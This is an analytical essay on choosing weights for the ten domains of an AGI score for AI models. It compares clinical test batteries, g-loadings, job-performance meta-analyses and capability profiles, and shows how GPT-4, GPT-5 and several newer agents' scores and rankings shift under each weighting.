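Most of these abilities are missing because clinicians measure them separately. The Woodcock–Johnson has an achievement battery for reading, writing and mathematics, and an optional library that includes the auditory tests. Pearson sells the Wechsler Memory Scale separately, and gives some of the same people both it and the Wechsler intelligence scale so that clinicians can compare memory with intelligence. Comparing ability with achievement also requires separate scores. If the ability score included reading, a child with dyslexia would score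 lower on it, and the clinician would partly be comparing her reading with itself.

A weight of zero in a clinical total therefore doesn't mean that an ability is unimportant to general intelligence. In McGrew's analysis, mathematics and reading/writing both reflected *g* more closely than reasoning did. An AGI score that gave neither any weight would reflect how clinicians organise their work, and would leave out most of the evidence that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in mathematics and writing.

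Clinical tests and the AGI score also use different scales. A Wechsler subtest scores people relative to others of the same age, so equal weights mean that scoring one standard deviation higher in speed makes up for scoring one lower in vocabulary. The AGI score uses a fixed scale, so the same weights would make ten points of speed worth half as much as ten points of knowledge, a trade-off that clinicians have not had to justify.

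### Two clinical weight sets for the ten domains

Despite these problems, clinical weights are worth testing on AI models because their designers chose them for a different purpose, long before anyone could gain from a model's AGI score. The table converts the Wechsler IQ and the fifth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson into weights for the ten domains. The "original" columns use each battery's own shares, with zeros for omitted domains. The "filled" columns give each omitted domain 10% and divide the rest among the covered domains in the battery's proportions.

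| Domain | Wechsler, original | Wechsler, filled | Woodcock–Johnson, original | Woodcock–Johnson, filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 28.6% | 14.3% | 18.75% | 13.1% |
| Reading and writing | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 28.6% | 14.3% | 18.75% | 13.1% |
| Working memory | 14.3% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 10% | 12.5% | 8.75% |
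| Long-term memory retrieval | 0% | 10% | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Visual processing | 14.3% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Speed | 14.3% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.75% |

Compared with equal shares, the original Wechsler weights shift 50 percentage points of the total weight between abilities, and the original Woodcock–Johnson weights shift 30. The filled sets shift only 8.6 and 6.25 points, respectively, so they can't change any system's AGI score by more than those amounts.

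Matching the tests to the domains takes some judgment. The Wechsler verbal subtests cover word meanings and how two things are alike, whereas the AGI domain for general knowledge also covers facts about science, history and culture. In the Woodcock–Johnson storage test, people retell a short story immediately after hearing it, and the memory tests in McGrew's analysis also have no delay. In the Woodcock–Johnson retrieval test, people name as many words in a category as they can in one minute, which corresponds to the 6 points for fluency but not to the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. Counting Verbal Analogies entirely as reasoning would raise reasoning's original share to 25% and lower that of knowledge to 12.5%.

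Filling the gaps also gives storage more weight in the Wechsler set (10%), where the battery doesn't test it, than in the Woodcock–Johnson set (8.75%), where the battery does. Untested abilities get the equal share of 10% each, so half of the weight in the filled Wechsler set and 30% in the filled Woodcock–Johnson set isn't based on clinical evidence.

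## What weights would best predict real-world performance?

Pearson defends its seven-subtest Wechsler total partly by arguing that it predicts outcomes such as school achievement better than a ten-subtest total would. A designer could choose weights solely to make the total the best predictor of an outcome that matters outside the test. But someone has to choose that outcome, which psychologists call the criterion, and different criteria lead to different weights.

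### From a criterion to a set of weights

Researchers test a large group of people on several abilities and record how each person does on the criterion, such as sales in the following year. Multiple regression then finds the coefficients, one for each ability, that best predict the criterion from the scores. The researchers convert the coefficients into shares and test them on new people, because regression also fits the quirks of its sample. Dawes's best weights lost accuracy on new cases for this reason.

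The coefficients are hard to trust because abilities overlap. Suppose reasoning correlates with job performance at 0.50 and knowledge at 0.45, and both scores are standardised. If the two abilities correlate with each other at *r*, reasoning's coefficient is (0.50 − 0.45*r*) ÷ (1 − *r*²) and knowledge's is (0.45 − 0.50*r*) ÷ (1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.8, these are 0.14 ÷ 0.36 = 0.39 and 0.05 ÷ 0.36 = 0.14. Knowledge predicts performance nearly as well as reasoning does but gets only about a quarter of the combined weight, because reasoning already accounts for most of what knowledge predicts.

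| Correlation between the abilities | Coefficient, reasoning | Coefficient, knowledge | Standard error with 200 people | Shares from coefficients | Shares from relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 54% and 46% | 56% and 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 61% and 39% | 58% and 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 74% and 26% | 59% and 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 100% and 0% | 60% and 40% |

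The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in each coefficient. It more than doubles from the first row to the last, although the sample stays the same size. At a correlation of 0.8, a researcher who repeated the study with another 200 people could easily find that knowledge deserved no weight, or about as much as reasoning. If knowledge correlated with performance at 0.40 and with reasoning at 0.9, its coefficient would be −0.26, and an AGI score that used these coefficients as weights would go down when a system knew more.

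Relative-importance methods avoid negative weights by dividing up the variance that the abilities explain together. With *r* = 0.8, reasoning alone explains 25% of the variance in performance, but it adds only 5.4 points when knowledge is already in the equation. The average of these two figures is 15.2. The same calculation gives 10.5 for knowledge, so the shares are 59% and 41%. These shares hardly change from row to row, but they no longer give the most accurate prediction, and averaging the two figures is only a convention.

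It is hard to tell from the data which weights are right. In the third row, a total with the best weights correlates with performance at 0.507 and a total with equal weights at 0.501. This difference is negligible for predicting people's performance, an example of Dawes's flat maximum. But an AI system with 100 in reasoning and 0 in knowledge would score 74 with the best weights and 50 with equal weights.

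### School results

Even among school outcomes, how well mental tests predict depends on which outcome is measured. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones) covering 240 samples and 105,185 people found that intelligence tests correlate at 0.54 with school grades, after corrections for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. The tests therefore explain about 29% of the variance in grades. A 2018 meta-analysis found that *g* explained 54% of the variance in academic achievement on average.

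In the 2018 analysis, *g* explained more of the variance than all the broad abilities combined. Most broad abilities explained less than 10%, and none explained more than 20%. A designer who took this at face value would have little reason to base the weights on school results, because *g* would still be the best guide.

*Effects of cognitive abilities on child and youth academic achievement* (2018), which used the WISC-V and a companion achievement test, found that cognitive abilities affect reading, writing and mathematics differently, and that some of the effects change with age. Working memory influenced most school skills, especially in younger children. The effect of *g* was strong, but it worked through the broad abilities and often overlapped with that of fluid reasoning. These results suggest that the best weights for predicting achievement depend on the school subject and the student's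 age.

McGrew and Barbara Wendling reviewed two decades of studies on how cognitive abilities relate to school skills. A summary sheet from Wayne RESA, a Michigan education agency, grades each link between an ability and a skill by how often studies found it statistically significant. The grade is high if they did at least 80% of the time, medium from 50% to 79%, and low from 30% to 49%. Teachers can use these grades to decide what to test, but the grades don't convert into weights. Significance depends on sample size as well as the strength of the link, so a weak link can get a high grade if the studies were large.

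School achievement is also a partly circular criterion for weighting an AGI score. Reading, writing and mathematics are already two of the ten domains, so reading scores would best predict reading achievement and get most of the weight because both measure the same skill.

### How well does general ability predict job performance?

For many years, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance was 0.51, from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of research on hiring methods. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces this figure to studies by the US Employment Service, which tested workers and asked their supervisors to rate them. The average correlation in the relevant studies was 0.28. Hunter raised it to 0.36 because supervisors' ratings are unreliable, and then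 to 0.51 to correct for range restriction.

Range restriction means that the people in a study differ less in test scores than the applicants did. If a firm hires only people with high scores, the correlation between scores and job performance among its employees understates the correlation among all applicants. Hunter used the spread of scores among workers in all jobs to estimate the spread among applicants for each job.

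Sackett and colleagues object that employers hadn't used the test to hire these workers, so scores would have a narrower range only to the extent that the test correlated with whatever the employers did use, such as interviews. For Hunter's correction to be right, that correlation would have to be at least 0.80, but the highest they could find between different hiring methods was around 0.50. At 0.50 or below, the proper correction is generally under 10%, compared with Hunter's 42%, so they drop the correction. After pooling the American studies with two European meta-analyses, they estimate the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.31.

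Newer data give a lower figure. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections.

Researchers still dispute these estimates. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disagree with the advice not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. Other critics object that the lower estimates don't control for job complexity. Sackett and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that including all jobs makes the comparison fairer, because estimates for interviews and other hiring methods also cover jobs of every complexity.

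The dispute affects the estimate of total predictive power more than the weights. Correcting the correlations leaves each ability's share unchanged if it raises them all by the same percentage, but changes the shares if employers screened more strictly on some abilities than on others. General ability accounts for 26% of the variance in job performance if the correlation is 0.51, and 5% if it is 0.22. Weights fitted to job performance would therefore reflect only a small part of what makes people good at their work.

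Sackett and colleagues also estimate that tests of job-specific knowledge correlate with job performance at 0.40, which is higher than their figure for general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave this kind of knowledge out of the AGI score.

### Do specific abilities add anything?

Malcolm Ree and James Earles concluded in 1991 that employers and trainers need little more than *g* to predict how well people will do. If they were right, workplace data couldn't supply separate weights for the broad abilities, because those abilities would add little to the prediction.

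Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, think earlier research was poorly suited to finding what specific abilities add to *g*. Ree and Earles used the American military's aptitude battery, which mostly tests verbal, quantitative and spatial ability. These abilities correlate so closely with *g* that they can hardly add to it. Ree and Earles also measured *g* as the first principal component of the test scores. Nye and colleagues argue that this component mixes what the tests share with what is specific to each, so it credits *g* with contributions from the specific abilities.

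Their meta-analysis covers 201 samples with data collected since 1990 and 896 correlations between mental ability and some aspect of job performance. They sorted the tests into the broad abilities of CHC theory, which they call "narrow". Only six of the eleven abilities on their list had usable job data. When performance on a job's core tasks was measured objectively, it correlated with reasoning at 0.28, reading and writing at 0.42, visual processing at 0.42, speed at 0.45 and mathematics at 0.47. Their formula also gives 0.47 for specialised knowledge, although their table prints 0.37. General ability correlated at 0.37. When supervisors rated the same kind of performance, every correlation was 0.14 lower.

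Their model adds a fixed amount for each ability and another for each kind of performance, so it can't show whether reasoning, say, matters more in training than in everyday work. The correlations were also 0.11 lower in studies that measured performance later than ability, which are the studies that test predictive validity.

Nye and colleagues then used several methods to work out what each ability contributes to core tasks when the others are taken into account.

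| | Ordinary regression | Ridge regression | Relative importance | After separating out *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | −0.77 | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.07 |
| Reasoning | 0.07 | −0.01 | 2.6% | −0.15 |
| Specialised knowledge | 0.18 | 0.09 | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Visual processing | 0.16 | 0.04 | 7.5% | 0.08 |
| Speed | 0.27 | 0.08 | 22.3% | 0.19 |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.06 | 18.3% | 0.01 |
| Reading and writing | 0.32 | 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.04 |

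The first column shows the same instability as the two-ability example, on a larger scale. Taken literally, its top row means that among people with the same six specific abilities, those with more general ability do much worse at their jobs. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, reduces the top-row coefficient to zero. For the last column, Nye and colleagues estimated *g* from what the six abilities have in common and measured how much each predicts beyond *g*. Mathematics has the largest coefficient of the six abilities in the first column and one close to zero in the last.

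All four methods use the same correlations, so the choice of method alone can make mathematics the heaviest domain or one of the lightest. Specialised knowledge and speed get high weights under all four, which is stronger evidence for them than a high weight under any one method. However, the finding for speed comes from only 15 studies, compared with 40 for mathematics.

Adding six specific abilities to general ability improved prediction considerably. The share of variance explained rose from 4% to 20% for core tasks and from 12% to 45% for training. These gains are calculated from correlations that Nye and colleagues assembled from many different studies, because no one group of workers had taken all the tests. Data from a single large sample would be more convincing.

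Smaller studies disagree about which abilities add most to prediction beyond general ability. According to Nye and colleagues, Lang and colleagues (2010) used a test given mainly in Germany and found that only a subtest related to visual processing made much difference. Stanhope and Surface (2014) found that a measure of how well people process spoken language helped predict training results, but the subtests of the military battery didn't. Each study could only show the predictive value of the abilities it tested, and no study here tested memory storage as the AGI score defines it.

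### Asking what jobs require

A designer could ask people who know a job which abilities it needs, instead of measuring who does well at it. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, contains ratings of this kind. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used them to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI. They linked AI applications such as image recognition and translation to O*NET's abilities, and weighted each ability by how much the occupation relies on it.

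An evaluator could turn the same ratings into weights for an AGI score by matching the O*NET abilities to the ten domains, averaging their importance over all occupations, and converting the averages into shares. These weights would avoid a weakness of both *g*-loadings and regression, which give no weight to an ability that everybody has equally. For example, nearly every office job requires reading, and an expert can rate it as essential even if all the workers read equally well.

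The evaluator still has to choose a scale for the ratings. O*NET rates importance from 1 to 5, so an ability rated 4 would get twice the weight of one rated 2 if the ratings were used directly. If the evaluator rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 100, the 4 becomes 75 and the 2 becomes 25, and the first ability gets three times the weight. The evaluator also has to decide whether a small occupation counts as much as a large one and how to treat strength and dexterity, which O*NET includes and the AGI score excludes.

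Nye and colleagues tested whether such ratings improve prediction. For each job, they checked whether the ability a study measured was among the three most important knowledge areas, skills or abilities in O*NET (or in the study's own analysis of the job). The correlation with performance was almost the same whether or not it was. This may be partly because cognitive tests correlate with one another, so other tests can stand in for the matching one. Nye and colleagues also suggest that their measures of performance were too broad to show the benefit of a specific ability. The finding is weak evidence against using O*NET ratings to describe what work requires, but it undercuts the claim that they would make a score more predictive.

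Tolan and colleagues (2021) linked jobs to AI benchmarks through the abilities that both require. They marked whether each of 14 abilities was needed for tasks drawn from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which builds on their work. Progress on a benchmark can then suggest which jobs AI might affect. A designer could also weight each ability by the share of job tasks that need it. But a yes-or-no mark doesn't show how much of an ability a task needs, so a task that needs simple arithmetic counts the same as one that needs calculus.

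### An example set of weights

Nye and colleagues provide the only numbers here that can be turned into domain weights without much guesswork. The table below uses their six abilities for the matching domains and gives the other four domains the equal share of 10% each. The first column divides the remaining 60% in proportion to the abilities' correlations with objectively measured core tasks. The other columns divide it by relative importance, leaving out the share for general ability because it isn't one of the ten domains.

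| Domain | Correlation, core tasks | Relative importance, core tasks | Relative importance, training | Relative importance, helping the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 11.2% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Reading and writing | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Mathematics | 11.2% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 6.7% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Working memory | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
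| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Visual processing | 10.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Auditory processing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Speed | 10.8% | 15.0% | 14.9% | 14.0% |

The last column is for predicting voluntary behaviour that benefits an employer, such as helping colleagues. Visual processing gets three times as much weight for predicting success in training as for predicting this behaviour.

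The second column is the example set to compare with the other schemes. It moves 13.5 percentage points of weight relative to equal shares, about as much as Reynolds's centrality prior. But Reynolds gives reasoning the highest weight and speed the lowest, whereas this set gives reasoning the lowest and speed the second highest. The weights proportional to correlations move only 3.3 points.

A 1.7% weight for reasoning looks absurdly low in a general intelligence score, and there are good reasons not to take it literally. Reasoning correlated less with job performance than the other five abilities did, but its difference from the meta-analysis's baseline wasn't statistically significant. Employers may also have hired only people who reason well enough for the job. Further differences in reasoning would then predict little about their performance, even if a machine that couldn't reason would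 do the job badly.

The match between the abilities and the domains is also imperfect. Nye and colleagues use "general knowledge" to mean mastery of specialised subjects, which they distinguish from the common cultural knowledge that the AGI domain mostly tests. If an evaluator decides that the two don't match and gives general knowledge the default 10%, the weight for speed rises to 17%. Sharing out the weight of general ability among the six abilities by their *g*-loadings, instead of dropping it, raises the weight for reasoning from 1.7% to 2.6%. As with the clinical sets, four of the ten weights have no evidence behind them.

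### Which outcome would count for an AI system?

All these weights come from data on people, who differ from one another at work in ways that AI systems don't. Speed may predict performance in an office because a worker who checks invoices faster gets through more of them. A language model that already reads far faster than any person gains little there by reading even faster. The obvious remedy is to use the performance of AI systems as the criterion.

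Several benchmarks now measure how well AI systems do paid work. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, asks professionals to compare AI systems' work with that of human experts on tasks from dozens of occupations. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents real freelance projects and checks whether a client could reasonably accept the results. Neither scores the systems on the ten abilities. To derive weights from either benchmark, somebody would have to score every system it covers on all ten, and Hendrycks and colleagues have published such scores for only two systems.

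The choice of criterion would probably change the weights a good deal. Memory storage would predict little about performance on an afternoon's task with every document supplied, because the system wouldn't need to remember anything from last week. If the criterion were a year's work as an employee, storage could easily be one of the most important domains. Hearing would matter for telephone support but hardly at all for writing reports. A designer who wanted a single set of weights would also have to decide how much each kind of work counts.

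Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a direct predictor of automation, so a poor match with GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't refute it. Fitting the weights to paid work would produce a different score from the same ten domains.

### Predicting AI performance from ability profiles

The best evidence that ability profiles can predict what AI systems do comes from a paper by Zhou and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026 according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. They rated AI systems and test questions on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability (how unusual it is and how much work it involves).

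A rating of 0 means a question makes no demand on an ability, and the highest level is 5 or more. Language models rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks by following written instructions. Zhou and colleagues checked that these ratings agreed with people's, and ran 15 language models on the questions. Each model's ability on a scale depends on how demanding a question it can manage, not on how it compares with other models.

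Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. It did better than programs that used the question's text instead of ratings, particularly on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen before. This matters because an average score is little help in predicting new cases. The researchers point out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but nobody can tell from that figure which questions it would get right.

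However, the method doesn't support a single set of weights, because it compares each ability with the level the question demands. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Equal weights would predict success, because the system's average ability (2.25) exceeds the task's average demand (1.25). But the system should fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. On another task, the second scale might not matter. Any weights would therefore have to summarise a particular mix of tasks and would change with that mix.

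The study also covers only part of what the AGI score does. Its tasks are all questions for text-based models, not paid work, so a method that predicts performance on them may not predict whether a system could finish a freelance project. Zhou and colleagues left out auditory processing because it didn't apply to these models. They also argue that working memory and processing speed are useful for describing people but tell us little about AI systems. Following their list would give no weight to three of the ten domains, including speed, one of the best predictors in the human data. Because the study didn't include these abilities, its results can't show whether leaving them out was right. An important part of the method's predictive power also comes from how unusual a question is, its volume and how easy it is to guess, so the abilities don't account for all of the method's success.

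### Why a few models can't determine ten weights

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, but they had thousands of questions for each, with varying demands. Fitting weights for an AGI score is harder because each model contributes only one data point, its overall result on the criterion.

Results from the two published profiles alone can't determine the weights. Suppose GPT-4 completed 16% of some set of paid tasks and GPT-5 completed 40% (invented figures). A score with 40% of the weight on mathematics and 60% on memory storage would match both results. So would one with 40% on memory retrieval, 40% on auditory processing and 20% on storage. But the two sets of weights would give different predictions for most other profiles. For a new model that scores 100 in mathematics, 40 in retrieval, and 0 in auditory processing and storage, the first set predicts 40% and the second 16%.

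Both models scored 0 in storage, so its weight can be 60% or 20% without affecting the fit. More models would narrow the choice, and nine with sufficiently different profiles would leave only one possible set of weights, since the weights must add up to 100%. But that set would fit perfectly even if the results were mostly noise, some of its weights might be negative, and no models would be left to test it on.

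Adding models of different ages helps less than it seems to, because newer models tend to be better in most domains at once, so regression can't easily separate the effects of different abilities. Suppose the ten scores correlated at 0.9 across models, contributed equally to the criterion, and together explained 80% of its variance. Each standardised coefficient would then be about 0.09. Estimating one with a standard error of 0.03 would take about 2,000 models, which would have to be more independent of one another than successive versions from the same few companies are.

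Developers could get around this by changing one ability at a time, as Reynolds suggests, before using deployment results to tune the weights. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that some abilities can change separately. In the models they tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, whereas quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and understanding of other people's minds improved in models trained to reason at length before answering. Such comparisons could show which abilities matter for a given task with far fewer than 2,000 models, though they would still need an agreed criterion.

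## How do AI models' scores and rankings move under each scheme?

Hendrycks and colleagues have published two profiles, of GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is too few to fit weights but enough to try out weights already chosen. The table applies Reynolds's centrality prior to both.

| Domain | Weight | GPT-4 score | Points added | GPT-5 score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 13% | 80 | 10.4 | 90 | 11.7 |
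| Reading and writing | 12% | 60 | 7.2 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 40 | 5.2 | 100 | 13.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 0 | 0 | 70 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 12% | 20 | 2.4 | 40 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | 40 | 2.8 | 40 | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 8% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 4.8 |
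| Speed | 6% | 30 | 1.8 | 30 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **29.8** | | **63.9** |

Equal shares give GPT-4 a score of 27 and GPT-5 a score of 57, so the Reynolds weights raise them by 2.8 and 6.9 points. This scheme moves 14 percentage points of weight from five domains in which GPT-5 averages 31 to five in which it averages 81 (counting each domain in proportion to the weight it loses or gains). The difference is about 49 points, and 14% of that is 6.9. The weight taken from storage and speed, two of GPT-5's weakest domains, accounts for nearly two thirds of its rise. GPT-4 gains less, mainly because the largest increase in weight goes to reasoning, where it scores zero.

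Reynolds's rule of thumb works poorly on these results. It treats a gap of up to 5 points between the two scores as harmless and one above 10 as a sign of an uneven profile. GPT-4's gap counts as harmless, although the model scores 80 in one domain and 0 in four others. GPT-5's gap falls between the two thresholds, although its domain scores range from 0 to 100. The rule detects unevenness only when a model's strengths are in the domains that Reynolds weights most heavily.

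### Weights that cover all ten domains

The next table repeats the calculation for every set of weights that covers all ten domains. The "filled" clinical sets give 10% to each domain that the battery leaves out of its total. The last row weights domains by their relative importance for core job tasks. The gaps are differences between unrounded scores.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
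| Equal shares | 27.0 | 57.0 | 30.0 |
| Centrality prior | 29.8 | 63.9 | 34.1 |
| *g*-loadings, McGrew's tests | 28.6 | 59.3 | 30.7 |
| Same loadings, long-term memory as one ability | 30.2 | 64.1 | 34.0 |
| Wechsler, filled | 29.0 | 60.7 | 31.7 |
| Woodcock–Johnson, filled | 28.4 | 60.1 | 31.8 |
| Job performance | 34.3 | 58.4 | 24.1 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score higher under every alternative than under equal shares. Every alternative gives general knowledge more than its equal share of 10%, from 12.6% in McGrew's set to 16.3% in the job-performance set. General knowledge is GPT-4's best domain, and GPT-5 scores 90 there. In people, knowledge and reasoning tend to go together, but a language model gets its facts from vast amounts of training text, which is how GPT-4 could score 80 in knowledge and 0 in reasoning. Weights taken from people therefore give extra credit for what is easiest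 for language models.

The two rows based on McGrew's loadings differ only in how they group long-term memory. GPT-5 gains 2.3 points over equal shares when storage and retrieval are separate abilities, and 7.1 points when they share the weight of one ability, which halves the weight of storage. So weights based on *g* raise GPT-5's score, but most of the rise can depend on that grouping.

In the filled clinical sets, extra weight on knowledge and reasoning adds 6.9 points to GPT-5's score in the Wechsler case and 5.0 in the Woodcock–Johnson case. Lower weights on working memory, vision and speed subtract 3.1 points in the Wechsler case. In the Woodcock–Johnson case, lower weights on those three and retrieval subtract 1.9. The weight on storage has no direct effect in either case because GPT-5 scores zero on storage.

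Job-performance weights help GPT-4 most, raising its score by 7.3 points. They cut reasoning to 1.7% and vision to 5%, which doesn't hurt GPT-4 because it scores zero in both. The same cuts lower GPT-5's score by 7.8 points, almost cancelling its gains from knowledge, mathematics and speed. Scores also depend on which aspect of work the weights are meant to predict. GPT-5 scores 56.6 with weights for success in training, the only figure here below its equal-weight score, and 60.0 with weights for helping the organisation. GPT-4 scores 32.2 and 34.8 respectively. Weights proportional to the plain correlations with core tasks barely change GPT-5's score, which is 57.2, and give GPT-4 28.7.

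### Weights that leave some domains out

The differences are larger when a scheme gives some domains no weight. Intelligence tests routinely do this, as does Caemmerer's model, which leaves out reading, mathematics and hearing. Its single long-term memory factor corresponds to the average of storage and retrieval.

| Weights | Domains covered | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Ability Index (Wechsler) | 3 | 32.0 | 72.0 | 40.0 |
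| Stanford–Binet | 5 | 28.0 | 68.0 | 40.0 |
| Wechsler IQ | 5 | 30.0 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| Woodcock–Johnson, fourth edition, with *g*-weights | 7 | 20.3 | 51.5 | 31.2 |
| *g*-loadings, Caemmerer's six abilities | 7 | 23.6 | 50.2 | 26.6 |
| Woodcock–Johnson, fifth edition | 7 | 26.3 | 48.8 | 22.5 |
| Woodcock–Johnson, fourth edition, tests weighted equally | 7 | 18.6 | 47.1 | 28.6 |

GPT-5's score now ranges from 47 to 72, a spread of 25 points, compared with about 7 points among the weight sets that cover every ability. For these two models, the choice of which abilities to include affects the score much more than how they are weighted.

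Leaving out domains can raise or lower a model's score. GPT-5 averages 54 in the five domains that the Wechsler IQ covers and 60 in the five that it doesn't, so dropping the second group would by itself lower its score by 3 points. But the IQ counts knowledge and reasoning double, which brings the score to 61.4. The General Ability Index also leaves out working memory and speed, where GPT-5 scores 40 and 30, and this raises the score to 72.0. The Stanford–Binet has no tests of long-term memory or speed and gives a fifth of the total to mathematics.

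The Woodcock–Johnson has the opposite effect. The fifth edition's total omits reading, mathematics and hearing, the three domains where GPT-5 averages 87. GPT-5 averages 44 in the other seven, and the extra weight on knowledge and reasoning only raises this to 48.8. The fourth edition's total includes hearing but treats long-term memory as one ability with one test. With equally weighted tests, GPT-5 scores 47.1 if that test counts as storage, where it gets zero, and 52.9 if it counts as retrieval. The publisher's *g*-weights raise the 47.1 to 51.5, because knowledge and reasoning gain weight while storage and speed lose some.

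With Caemmerer's loadings, GPT-5's *g*-based score is 50.2, 7 points below its equal-weight AGI score, because her model omits three domains, including GPT-5's two best. Within the six abilities she does include, *g*-weights raise GPT-5's score by 1.8 points and lower GPT-4's by 1.4 compared with equal shares.

The formula that best estimates a person's *g* from those loadings puts about 88% of the weight on reasoning. It would give GPT-4 about 3% and GPT-5 about 67%. The 3% score reflects almost none of GPT-4's ability to write essays and answer exam questions. But someone who thinks general intelligence is simply fluid reasoning should accept it.

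GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do change how much progress there seems to have been between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 leads by 22.5 points with weights from the fifth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, 40 with weights from the Stanford–Binet and about 64 with weights from the best estimate of *g*.

Researchers still use these profiles as if they were current. In September 2026, Jolakoski and colleagues used GPT-5's 2025 scores as those of "the frontier model". They put reasoning, working memory and speed into a fluid group, where GPT-5 has 46.7% of the available points, and knowledge, literacy, mathematics, storage and retrieval into an acquired group, where it has 66.0%. They left out hearing and vision. The plain average of the two groups is 56.3%, close to GPT-5's AGI score of 57%. The match is partly luck, because GPT-5 averages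 50% in the two omitted domains, which is near its overall score. GPT-4 has zero in both, and its plain average is 30.3%, compared with an AGI score of 27%. Jolakoski and colleagues do not use the plain average. They combine the groups on an IQ-like scale and divide by a human baseline, which gives 54% for GPT-5.

### Rank changes among newer models

There is no newer ten-domain profile to reweight, so the best evidence on rankings comes from AI tests that use other categories. *GIM* (2026) is similar to a ten-domain profile in that its tasks combine several cognitive abilities and it reports each model's score by category. But it assigns each question one primary category, however many abilities the question needs, so its categories can't substitute for the domains.

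*Dual Exam* (2026) is more useful here because it reports the same results under two sets of weights. It tests ten AI agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks step by step) on 1,088 items in 15 categories, grouped into four domains: physical, digital, social and scientific. The domains are settings for tasks, such as finding a route through a house or using a website, rather than mental abilities, so the totals below illustrate reweighting but are not AGI scores.

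The main ranking weights every item equally, so the physical domain, which has the most items, gets 48% of the total, the digital 23%, the social 18% and the scientific 10%. The alternative gives each domain 25%, which moves 23 percentage points of weight from the physical domain to the other three, more than Reynolds's 14. The last column adds a calculation from the published category scores that weights the 15 categories equally. Ranks are in brackets.

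| Model | Items equal | Domains equal | Categories equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.3 (1) | 32.5 (1) | 34.1 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.7 (2) | 22.7 (3) | 22.0 (3) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20.1 (3) | 20.8 (5) | 18.7 (7) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20.0 (4) | 19.7 (6) | 19.4 (5) |
| Kimi K3 | 19.8 (5) | 21.5 (4) | 21.3 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.3 (6) | 23.2 (2) | 23.5 (2) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 16.1 (7) | 19.5 (7) | 19.2 (6) |
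| Seed 2.1 Pro | 12.7 (8) | 16.8 (8) | 15.1 (8) |
| MiniMax M3 | 11.7 (9) | 11.6 (10) | 10.0 (10) |
| MiMo V2.5 | 11.4 (10) | 13.5 (9) | 13.9 (9) |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, ranks first under every scheme. Four models beat it on social tasks, but its lead elsewhere is large. If the other three domains shared the remaining weight equally, the social domain would need about 70% of the total before any model passed Astra.

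The order below first place is much less stable. Weighting domains equally reverses the order of 7 of the 45 pairs of models and moves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth to second. Gemini 3.6 Flash is third when items count equally, fifth when domains do and seventh when categories do. The models ranked second to fifth in the main ranking are within a point of one another, so small changes in score can reorder them.

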